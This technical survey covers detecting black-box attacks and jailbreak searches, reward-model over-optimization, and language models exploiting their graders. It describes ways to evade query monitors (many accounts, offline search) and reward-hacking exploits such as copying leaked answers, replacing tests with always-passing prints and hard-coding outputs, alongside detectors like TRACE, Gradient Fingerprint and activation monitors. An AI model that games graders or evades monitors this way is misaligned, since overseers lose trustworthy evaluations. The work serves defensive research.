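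Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this conflict. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate of such systems and shows how that rate trades off against the false positive rate.

A more selective rule may help. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-duplicates of requests the service has already refused. This rule would not flag the homework question, but someone whose innocent request was wrongly refused is also likely to rephrase it.

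### Queries spread over many accounts

A monitor that keeps a separate history for each account is easy to evade. With the 50-neighbour rule, an attacker who sends only 50 queries from each account never sets off an alarm, and the boundary-following attack in the table would need about 295 accounts to do this. Some newer monitors have the same limitation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) collects evidence across a user's sessions but assumes the attacker keeps to one user ID.

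Real operators have far more accounts than the 97 needed for a disguised image attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns to copy its models' abilities by training other models on their answers. The campaigns, which Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, enough for about 200 such image attacks.

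These campaigns collected answers rather than searching for a jailbreak, but their queries showed a similar pattern. Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also used internet addresses and request metadata to identify those responsible, and in one campaign the accounts shared payment methods. The network of 20,000 accounts mixed in unrelated customer requests to make detection harder. Anthropic gives no detection or false positive rates. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) reports another campaign, dating back to early July, that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

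If the service cannot link the accounts and the queries look ordinary, the defender has little evidence of a search. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) studies this case for harmful tasks split into permissible requests. If other people make the same requests from equally new accounts, a monitor must treat their requests and the attacker's alike. A rule that blocks only 1% of the ordinary requests then blocks only about 1% of the attacker's, and the attacker can retry those.

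Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring rules, and none could stop the attacks while blocking at most 1% of matching ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. A search is easier to detect than a split task as long as its queries resemble one another, but an attacker who hides the resemblance can make it nearly as hard to detect. Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs something more, such as reliable links between accounts or a cost for opening new ones.

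### Searches that the service never receives

Stateful detection cannot work when the search takes place elsewhere. An attacker with a private copy of the model can run millions of trials on it and send the service only the most successful input, so the service has no record of similar queries to compare it with. The same applies to a search on a similar model, if the result transfers to the target. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) reports that jailbreaks found on small, freely downloadable models also worked on leading commercial systems.

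Chen and colleagues therefore combined their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made for other models. This reduced the error rate under a transferred one-step attack from 74% to 14%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 8% to 15%.

An attacker may also not need to search. If any misclassified picture will do, rather than an altered version of a particular one, the attacker can send unrelated photographs to the classifier. With a classifier that is 92% accurate, the attacker can expect an error after about 13 photographs.

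Even a search that passes through the service may end before its result causes harm. The jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used. Someone who obtained one could use it from a new account without repeating any of the 660,000 queries. The service could recognize the jailbreak only if it had kept a record of the search or had some other test for the prompt itself.

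## Testing answers that were optimized against a reward model

A developer who trains a chatbot against a reward model already knows that the answers were optimized, but needs to find out whether the optimization has gone past the point where it improves them. The reward model's rating usually keeps rising either way, so a useful test needs a second measurement.

### From human comparisons to a rating

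To build a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains a model r to predict which one they prefer. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(a) − r(b))}).

An answer that the reward model scores two points higher than another should win 88% of human comparisons between them. Best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning then raises this score without asking people again.

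The reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers that the chatbot wrote before this search. The search can lead to kinds of answers that were rare in those comparisons, and the patterns the reward model learned may not hold for them. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the optimized answers will keep getting longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

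### How true quality rises and falls

Tracking true quality through a long search would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

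Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gold rating rose by approximately

R(d) = d·(α − β·d) under best-of-N, and

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d) under reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, separately for each method. In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β the later loss. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after searches with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

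The slope of the best-of-N curve is α − 2βd, so the gold rating peaks at d = α/(2β), where it has risen by α²/(4β). Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with ratings measured in standard deviations of the gold rating. Gao and colleagues found that proxy ratings grow roughly in proportion to d, so suppose also that the proxy rating rises by 1.0 for each unit of d.

| Drafts (N) | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in proxy rating | Rise in gold rating | Gap |
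|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 | 1.56 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 1.67 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 2.63 |

The gap has two parts. The first comes from the difference between the starting slopes, 1.0 and 0.8, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the selection of lucky errors. The second comes from β, which they attribute mostly to the reward model failing on answers unlike those it learned from. The two parts grow from 0.31 and 0.49 with 30 drafts to 0.63 and 2.00 with 60,000, so most of the growth comes from the second.

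Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold ratings fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold rating. The size of the optimized model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold ratings at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests that a stopping point found on a small model may also work for a larger one trained against the same reward model. The researchers tried only these two sizes.

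The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written reference answers. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

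### Comparing the rating with an independent score

These curves suggest a simple test. The developer collects answers to a fixed set of prompts before training and at several points during it. Both the reward model and an independent judge score every answer. To put the two scores on a common scale, the developer divides each by its standard deviation among the answers from before training. The test statistic is the average rise in the reward model's score minus the average rise in the judge's score.

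A growing gap shows that the search is selecting for the reward model's errors. It doesn't show that the answers are getting worse, which would appear as a fall in the independent score. In the table, the gap is already 0.80 at 30 drafts, when more searching would still improve the answers.

Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.7 among ordinary answers. With about 300 answers from each of the two points in training, the developer has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations at a 1% false positive rate.

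A single answer is far less informative, because the ratings for one question jump around while averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues list the best-of-N winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy rating of 0.23 and a gold rating of 0.48. With 100 drafts, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy rating of 0.90 and a gold rating of −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold rating of 0.55. The gold model rated this wrong answer above the right one, the sponge, so its ratings are only a stand-in for quality.

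A second reward model can serve as the judge instead of a person. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimizing against one reward model did not improve ratings from another trained on the same data. The second model can therefore reveal errors peculiar to the first, but not errors they share. Gao and colleagues warn that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what people want. A judge that copies the labels perfectly would have the same mismatch.

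KL divergence is a poor substitute for a judge. Wang and colleagues point out that it adds up all changes in probability regardless of their meaning, so a model can take on a flattering tone with little increase in KL. Adding a KL penalty to training doesn't fix this. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty raised the proxy rating at a given KL divergence but not the gold rating. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

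After the independent score starts to fall, it can sometimes recover as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, under best-of-N, average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. This holds if quality has at most one peak when plotted against the proxy score, but not for every pattern of quality. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy score and those above the 99.999th. The winner is then good 95% of the time with 50 drafts, 6% of the time with 5,000 and 99% of the time with 500,000. The average gold ratings that Gao and colleagues measured had only one peak, so stopping at a clear fall is sensible, though it isn't guaranteed to work.

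### An outlier test inside the reward model

An independent judge can be slow or expensive. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed detecting over-optimization from a reward model's internal representation of an answer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test.

Both papers use a special kind of reward model, which squeezes each answer x into a short code s before rating it. A language model reads the answer and outputs a list of averages m(x) and a list of spreads v(x), typically with 128 numbers in each. The code is s = m(x) + v(x)·ε, where ε is random noise, and a small network g turns the code into a rating. For a preferred answer with code s₁ and a rejected one with code s₂, training maximizes

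ln P(g(s₁) beats g(s₂)) − κ·(KL₁ + KL₂).

The first term rewards correct predictions of which answer people prefer. KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far the distribution of each code is from a standard normal distribution, and the constant κ, usually 0.1, sets how strongly training penalizes this distance. The code can carry information about the answer only if its distribution moves away from the standard normal, so training tends to drop details that don't help predict preference.

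The test then has five steps.

1. The developer computes the codes of answers that the chatbot wrote before reinforcement learning.
2. The developer fits a Gaussian distribution to these codes, which means computing their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ.
3. For each answer written during or after reinforcement learning, the developer computes the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
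4. If the original codes are Gaussian with k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The p-value, 1 − F_k(d²), where F_k is the cumulative distribution function, is the chance that an original answer would lie at least this far from the average.
5. The developer flags every answer with a p-value below 0.01 and reports the flagged share.

With 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 for original answers, and the test flags an answer when d² exceeds about 168. If training has changed nothing, the test should flag 1% of answers, so only the excess over 1% is evidence of a change.

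The 2024 version used a rougher index. It grouped the codes of the new answers into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest original answer, and added up these distances, weighted by cluster size. A sudden jump in the total served as the alarm. The researchers also wrote a stopping rule, which ends training when the latest change in the index is more than ten times the average of the earlier changes. Unlike the flagged share, the index depends on how many answers the developer tests, and it doubles if they test twice as many from the same clusters.

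### Results of the outlier test

Miao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 labelled an answer as reward-hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request, or strayed far from the question. In all 60 combinations of model and prompt set, the answers labelled as reward-hacked were much farther from the original answers than the other answers were. Euclidean and cosine distance, which ignore the covariance of the codes, did not separate the two groups.

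The flagged share stayed low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later. The researchers tracked it on three prompt sets for all four models and on all 15 sets for Llama 2. With an ordinary reward model, GPT-4's preference for the chatbot's answers also declined late in training, so the rise in the flagged share was consistent with an evaluation that played no part in the reward. In a trial on two prompt sets, stopping Llama 2's training when the flagged share rose produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than those from training to the end or using a KL penalty.

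The distance test works only in the compressed code. In an ordinary reward model's activations, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. A developer with an ordinary reward model can still use the test by training a second, compressed one as a monitor. In many of the experiments, the chatbot was trained against an ordinary reward model, and the compressed one was used only to compute the distances.

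The Gaussian assumption is a weak point because small errors in the fitted distribution add up across 128 dimensions. If the original answers are spread 10% more widely in every direction than Σ implies, the test flags about 24% of them instead of 1%. Before fitting, the researchers discard original answers that lie far from the centre, which makes the remaining codes look more Gaussian but may make Σ too small. A developer can avoid the assumption by ranking each new answer's distance among the distances of original answers kept out of the fit, much as the quantile test ranks scores.

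GPT-4's three criteria describe answers that look bad to almost any reader, so the experiments also do not show whether other kinds of failure, such as a fluent answer with an invented fact, are outliers. Miao and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They plot the separation but give no true or false positive rates, which a developer would need to judge how reliable a flag on a single answer is. The evidence so far supports using the share of flagged answers to monitor a training run, but not using a flag to judge an individual answer.

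### Penalizing the distance during training

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty. They trained the chatbot to maximize r(x) − γ·d(x), where r(x) is the rating, d(x) is the Mahalanobis distance, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

They justify the penalty by relating it to worst-case planning. Suppose the true rating is a weighted sum θ·s of the numbers in the code, centred so that their average is zero. The human comparisons determine the weights only approximately, so the true θ may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂. The lowest rating that any of these weights gives to the answer is

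θ̂·s − √B · √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s),

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid. The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance, so the penalty amounts to using the most pessimistic rating that is still consistent with the comparisons. The derivation assumes that preferred and rejected answers are independent draws from the same distribution of codes. This can hold only roughly, since training shapes the code to tell them apart.

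To check whether the penalty improved the answers, the researchers had GPT-4 compare chatbots trained with and without it. Both chatbots were trained against the compressed reward model. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that the penalized chatbot won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm (general requests) | PKU-SafeRLHF (safety prompts) |
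|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 17.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 36.4 / 18.2 |

The penalized chatbot won more often than it lost in all 16 comparisons. Its lead was largest on the two sets of safety prompts, where the compressed reward model alone had not fully prevented over-optimization. Against a chatbot trained with a KL penalty, it won 51% to 62% of the time and lost 13% to 17% on helpfulness prompts, but it led by only 4 to 6 percentage points on harmlessness prompts.

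The flagged share also fell, but this is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the penalty reduces the same distance that the test measures. GPT-4's preferences are stronger evidence because GPT-4 contributed nothing to the reward, but they are not a fully separate check, since the same version of GPT-4 also labelled the hacked answers. In the 2024 paper, Miao and colleagues noted that win rates judged by GPT-4 vary with the wording of its instructions. Confirming the improvement would require human ratings or a judge with different weaknesses.

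The 2024 paper included a simulation with a gold model, but it tested only the compressed reward model, not the distance penalty. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the chatbot and the largest proxies had 1.4 billion. With an ordinary proxy, the gold rating eventually fell while the proxy rating kept rising, and the fall was worse when the researchers reversed 25% of the preference labels. With the compressed proxy, both ratings kept rising whether or not the labels contained errors. Compression therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, even without the penalty.

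### Disagreement among several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and compare their ratings. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model should get a high rating from it and lower ratings from the others. A wide spread in the ratings would then be a sign of over-optimization.

Most research uses such ensembles to prevent over-optimization rather than to detect it. The chatbot trains on the average rating, the lowest rating, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. According to Wang and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) showed that this substantially reduces over-optimization under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues later found that a single compressed reward model did better than all three kinds of ensemble. With Llama 2 on helpfulness prompts, it won 44%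 to 49% of comparisons and lost 15% to 18%.

Disagreement is a weaker detector than this success suggests, because models built in similar ways make similar mistakes. Suppose five reward models have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging the five ratings reduces the variance of the error by only 16%, and adding more models can never reduce it by more than 20%. The spread of the ratings reflects only the errors that the models don't share, so an answer that exploits a shared error can get five similarly high ratings.

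Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models did better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final stage. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but even the more varied ensembles rated several kinds of bad answer highly, because all the members made similar errors.

Studies that use disagreement within an ensemble to find errors have had poor results. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports one negative result and describes an earlier one by Gleave and Irving (2022). Gleave and Irving found that using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose training data worked no better than choosing the data at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the ensemble's actual errors, which they attributed partly to all the members being derived from the same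 language model. High disagreement is therefore a reason to examine an answer, but low disagreement is only weak evidence that the answer's score is correct.

### Editing the answer and scoring it again

A more direct way to find out what a reward model responds to is to edit one thing in an answer and see how the rating changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Wang et al., 2025) proposes doing this during training, comparing edits that change the formatting with edits that damage the content. If the rating depends mainly on the formatting, a rise in the rating probably does not reflect better answers.

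For example, suppose an optimized answer about medicine doses gets a rating of 4.0. Removing its headings and bold type lowers the rating by 1.5 points, but replacing the correct dose with a dangerous one lowers it by only 0.2. The developer should run the same edits on answers from before training. If removing the formatting lowers those ratings by 1.5 points as well, the reward model has a weakness, but this result isn't evidence that the chatbot has learned to exploit it. Evidence of exploitation would be that optimized answers contain more formatting than the earlier ones, and that the extra formatting accounts for most of the increase in ratings.

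The method needs only the reward model's ratings, so it also works on a reward model that the developer cannot look inside. The method can find only weaknesses that someone has written an edit for, so Wang and colleagues class it as a test for surface features such as formatting and length. Each edit must also change only the feature being tested. Deleting headings, for example, can make a long answer harder to follow, and a lower rating may then be deserved.

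Another method described by Wang and colleagues, Adversarial Reward Auditing, trains an auditor on the reward model's activations to tell exploited ratings from genuine ones. It doesn't require handwritten edits, but the auditor has to learn from examples what exploitation looks like.

### Length and other simple counts

Length is the easiest sign of optimization to check, because the developer only has to compare the average length of answers before and after training. Reward models often overrate long answers, and Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, chatbots trained against an ordinary reward model wrote considerably longer answers than those trained against the compressed one, across a wide range of prompts.

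Longer answers can be better, since people often prefer detail. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the developer can compare answers of about the same length from before and after optimization. If the new answers have higher ratings overall but not when compared with old answers of similar length, length explains the gain, and the developer can ask people whether the extra text is useful.

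Over-optimization can also continue after a developer corrects for length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, penalizing long answers changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones did. A steady average length is therefore weak evidence that training has gone well, especially for a large model.

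Comparing how often each word appears in answers from before and after training can reveal habits that nobody thought to look for, such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which would hardly change the length of its answers. If the developer tests 50,000 words with a 1% false positive rate for each, the test would flag about 500 even if training had changed nothing. The developer therefore needs to apply the Bonferroni correction or check the flagged words on a second sample of answers.

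## Testing whether a model exploited its grader

Passing an automatic grader, such as a code test suite or a math answer key, is weak evidence that a model exploited it, because honest answers also pass. Better evidence comes from how the model reached its answer, which files it changed, or its activations as it wrote.

Reward hacking on such tasks relies on a loophole, such as a leaked answer or a flawed test. Sometimes the model's chain of thought openly describes the exploit. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi et al., 2025) calls the exploit implicit when the chain of thought looks sound and conceals it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham et al., 2026) gives an example from mathematics, in which the prompt contained the correct answer, 6, disguised as a problem number. The model wrote plausible reasoning that ended in 6 and never mentioned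 the problem number, but without the hint it answered 5.

### How researchers label exploits

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need to know which answers were exploits. In most experiments they planted the loophole themselves, so they can change it and see whether an answer still passes.

If the loophole is a leaked answer, an evaluator can replace the correct hint with a wrong one and run the model again. An answer counts as an exploit if it passes with the correct hint and fails with the wrong one, and as honest if it passes with both. This test is stricter than removing the hint, because a model may copy an available answer even when it can solve the problem itself. Such a model would pass with no hint, but would fail if it copied a wrong one.

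The labels contain some noise because the model has to answer again. If an honest model solves a problem half the time and the researchers rerun it once, a correct answer has a 50% chance of being followed by a failure and labeled an exploit. Several reruns would reduce this error.

If the loophole is in the grader, researchers can fix it and regrade the same response, which avoids this noise. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* scores each program with two evaluators. A leaky one supplies the training reward, and a strict one is used only to audit the results.

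Both methods find only exploits that worked. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite their own tests during reinforcement learning. The models tried this from the start but mostly failed, because they wrote tests that their own programs could not pass. Labels based on success would have missed most of these early attempts. The models then went back to solving the problems, earned little reward, and finally learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed.

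In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) label attempts to exploit the grader separately from successes. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B worked on programming problems, writing and testing code in up to three rounds. For most runs, GPT-5.4 compared the original and final files, looked at the hidden test results, and decided whether the files contained a shortcut such as a deleted test or a hard-coded output. Fixed rules labelled the rest as honest. In an audit of 305 runs, a person helped by a language model agreed with 97% of the labels.

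The choice of label can reverse a detector's results. On test problems where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 runs contained a shortcut, but only 333 of those runs passed the visible tests through the shortcut while the program failed the hidden ones. Detectors trained to recognize only this kind of success had AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for shortcuts in general. All but one scored below 0.5, so these detectors usually rated a shortcut as less suspicious than honest work. Their training data labeled failed shortcuts as negative examples. Detectors trained on all shortcuts reached 0.95 to 0.998.

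Long runs by AI agents often have no single hint to change, so researchers use a language model to judge them. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a judge gave each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 marks the first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more marks a deliberate bypass in the submitted work. *Incident-Arena* (2026) uses the same two levels and separately counts the exploits that earned the reward. Because the judge is itself a detector, its labels cannot be used to measure how many exploits it missed.

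### TRACE

A model that copies a leaked answer doesn't need its own reasoning to reach it. TRACE, Wang, Joshi and colleagues' method, tests for this by cutting the reasoning short at several points and forcing the model to answer immediately. For math problems, the tester samples five answers at each point and records the share that pass. For code, the tester samples one program and usually records the share of test cases it passes. The TRACE score is the area under the curve when these shares are plotted against the fraction of the reasoning kept.

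Suppose two answers both pass with their full reasoning, and the tester cuts each one at four earlier points.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The area between neighbouring points is their average pass rate times the distance between them. The total area is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275 for answer A and 0.25 × (0.8 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 0.90 for answer B. Answer A needed most of its reasoning to pass, while B could have passed with almost none.

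The detection threshold is the average TRACE score of the model before reinforcement learning. The idea is that this model passes mainly on easy problems, which need little reasoning. If the model needs even less reasoning on harder problems after reinforcement learning, it has probably found a shortcut.

The researchers planted four loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number, or the grader accepted any negative number. In code, either the prompt contained a solution, or the grader passed any program containing the word "else". They compared TRACE with a chain-of-thought monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning.

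With leaked mathematics answers and a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. With leaked code solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE's F1 also rose above 0.8 in mathematics when only part of the training data had a loophole, a setup closer to a real training set.

Two simpler measures, reasoning length and KL divergence from the starting model, did not distinguish the hacking model from the honest one because they changed in similar ways in both models during training. Length fails because a model can write a long justification for an answer it already has. In one example, the reasoning seemed to correct a mistake, but when forced to answer before the correction, the model could already give the hinted answer.

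The negative-number loophole was especially hard for the monitor to detect. The model reasoned normally and added a minus sign to the final answer, so nearly all the text looked honest. TRACE caught these answers because the model also gave negative numbers when the tester cut its reasoning short.

TRACE therefore measures how little effort a model needs to earn the reward, and its signal should weaken if the exploit needs long reasoning. In a related experiment, the researchers disguised the hint as a calculation, such as by replacing 12 with 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn this exploit, and they had to work out the hint in their chain of thought, where the largest monitor could detect it. TRACE and chain-of-thought monitoring may therefore complement each other. Neither works if the model writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model when the grader passed any program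 containing "else".

A model can also show low effort without exploiting a loophole. It may reach the answer to an easy problem immediately but keep writing, or guess correctly from a short list of choices. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to overthink in general, which raises its TRACE scores even when there is no loophole. The researchers suggest measuring this increase on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold. Such problems would also help when the starting model already exploits the loophole, because its high average score would otherwise make the threshold too high.

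### Gradient Fingerprint

Gradient Fingerprint, developed by Wang, Pham and colleagues, tests for exploitation by examining the model's internal computation. Given a prompt and a response, it computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely. The method assumes that copying a leaked answer and solving the problem call for different changes, even when the two responses look alike.

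The method first selects the five layers where the activations change most from the layer before. It adds a small set of trainable parameters φ to these layers and computes the gradient

g = ∇_φ [−Σ ln p(y_t | x, earlier tokens of y)].

It then multiplies g by a fixed random matrix M, which compresses g while roughly preserving the angles between gradients, and scales the result to length 1, giving the fingerprint Mg/‖Mg‖.

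Next, the k-means algorithm divides the fingerprints into two clusters. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert and had to recognize suspicious patterns without being told the loophole. Each response then gets the score

e^{−d_h} / (e^{−d_h} + e^{−d_n}),

where d_h and d_n are its squared distances from the centres of the hacking and non-hacking clusters. A response halfway between them scores 0.5.

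| Task and loophole | Gradient Fingerprint | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, leaked solution | About 80% | 60% | 10% |
| Logic questions, guessing | About 80% | About 60% | About 40% |

These F1 scores come from checkpoints where the model exploited the loophole but did not yet rely on it almost completely. In mathematics, Gradient Fingerprint detected exploits from the earliest checkpoints, where TRACE reached at most 53% and the monitor at most 43%.

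How good these scores are depends on the share p of responses that were exploits, because a rule that flags every response has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). An F1 of 80% beats this rule only when fewer than two-thirds of the responses are exploits, and an F1 of 60% only when fewer than 43% are. The comparison also slightly favours Gradient Fingerprint, because it involved inspecting 32 examples and the other two methods did not.

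Some evidence suggests the gradients add information. Clustering activations from the same layers, or training a classifier on them with labels, usually worked less well. Exploits and honest answers did not differ clearly in response length or gradient size.

The method becomes less accurate when more than 90% of responses are exploits, because k-means tends to form clusters of similar size and puts some exploits in the wrong one. The same tendency should reduce accuracy when exploits are very rare. If 1% of responses are exploits, k-means may instead separate long problems from short ones, or one topic from another. The trace would be absent if the exploit and the honest solution required similar changes to the model.

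An expert also has to identify which cluster contains the exploits. The researchers note that implicit exploits can still leave small inconsistencies in the reasoning. If the 16 most typical examples contained no such inconsistencies, the expert could be unable to label the clusters even if the method had split the responses correctly.

### Fitting a monitor before the behaviour appears

A developer may want a monitor in place before training produces exploits, but many probes learn from a model that already misbehaves. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) mentions several examples, including September 2026 work by Leon Bergen and colleagues on reward hacking during evaluations. The paper's own monitor learns from written examples instead.

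The researchers started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that almost never exploited the grader in their tests. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 sample responses to programming problems. About half used an exploit, and the rest solved the problem honestly, some after considering and rejecting an exploit. The researchers then ran GPT-OSS-20B on these responses and recorded its activations.

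The monitor uses a framework called Representational Effective Theory. An encoder compresses the activations up to token t into a list z_t of 128 numbers, and a small network T predicts the next list from the current one. Training minimizes

average ‖T(z_t) − z_{t+1}‖₁ + 0.1 · (labelling error).

The first term favours a summary that captures how the model's computation develops over the text. The second term trains the first number in z_t to indicate whether the current passage adopts or carries out an exploit. A fixed function turns that number into a score between 0 and 1.

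The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-20B trained for 360 steps of reinforcement learning with a flawed grader. This version exploited the grader in about half of its responses. The monitor's AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995. A whole response was flagged if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. Among the 553 responses tested, this rule flagged every hacked response and 14 labelled honest. If about half of the 553 were honest, the false positive rate was about 5%.

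Some of the false alarms look justified. Ten of the 14 responses contained reasoning about an exploit, and in one of them the model had committed to an exploit but the response ended before it gave an answer. The labels came from matching only the final answer against fixed patterns for known exploits, and nobody ran the code to check whether the exploits worked. A response that planned an exploit and then abandoned it would still count as honest under labels like those of Jiang and colleagues, which are also based only on the final files.

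The token-level figure comes from an easier test than it may appear, because the researchers excluded the passages where a monitor is most likely to be wrong, namely those that merely considered an exploit and suspicious ones in responses labelled honest. They describe their alarm rule as exploratory, so its 100% detection rate may not carry over to new data. The experiment covers one model update and one random seed.

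The prompt may also have helped the monitor, because it described the three loopholes, called them hacks, and told the model not to use them. The model often repeated these words in its reasoning, and one of the false alarms came mainly from text denying that the answer used an exit hack. The monitor may therefore partly detect talk about exploits rather than exploits themselves. A simple probe trained on the same texts did worse, which suggests that the monitor picks up more than the simplest differences in activations. A test whose prompt does not name the loopholes would be more informative.

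### Monitoring code as the model writes it

Jiang and colleagues' detector, HackTrace, also reads activations while the model works, but it is trained on the model's own runs. Its main version uses activations from two layers to score each token, then averages the eight highest scores. An exploit may take only one line of a long program, so an average over all tokens could hide it, much as ordinary text hides a short string found by search from a perplexity filter.

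The complete detector adds up four scores, three based on activations and one on simple features of the finished files, such as removed test cases or expected outputs copied into the program. The researchers compared it with several alternatives. For one of them, a self-report probe, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, supplied the answer "Yes", and read the activations at that point.

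| Detector | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Language model asked to judge | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.998 | 30.8 ms |
| Activations while writing | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| Activations and files combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

The researchers computed each AUROC within single programming problems and then averaged across problems, because a detector could otherwise do well by recognizing problems where shortcuts are common. At a 1% false positive rate, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts, compared with 91% to 93% for the self-report probes.

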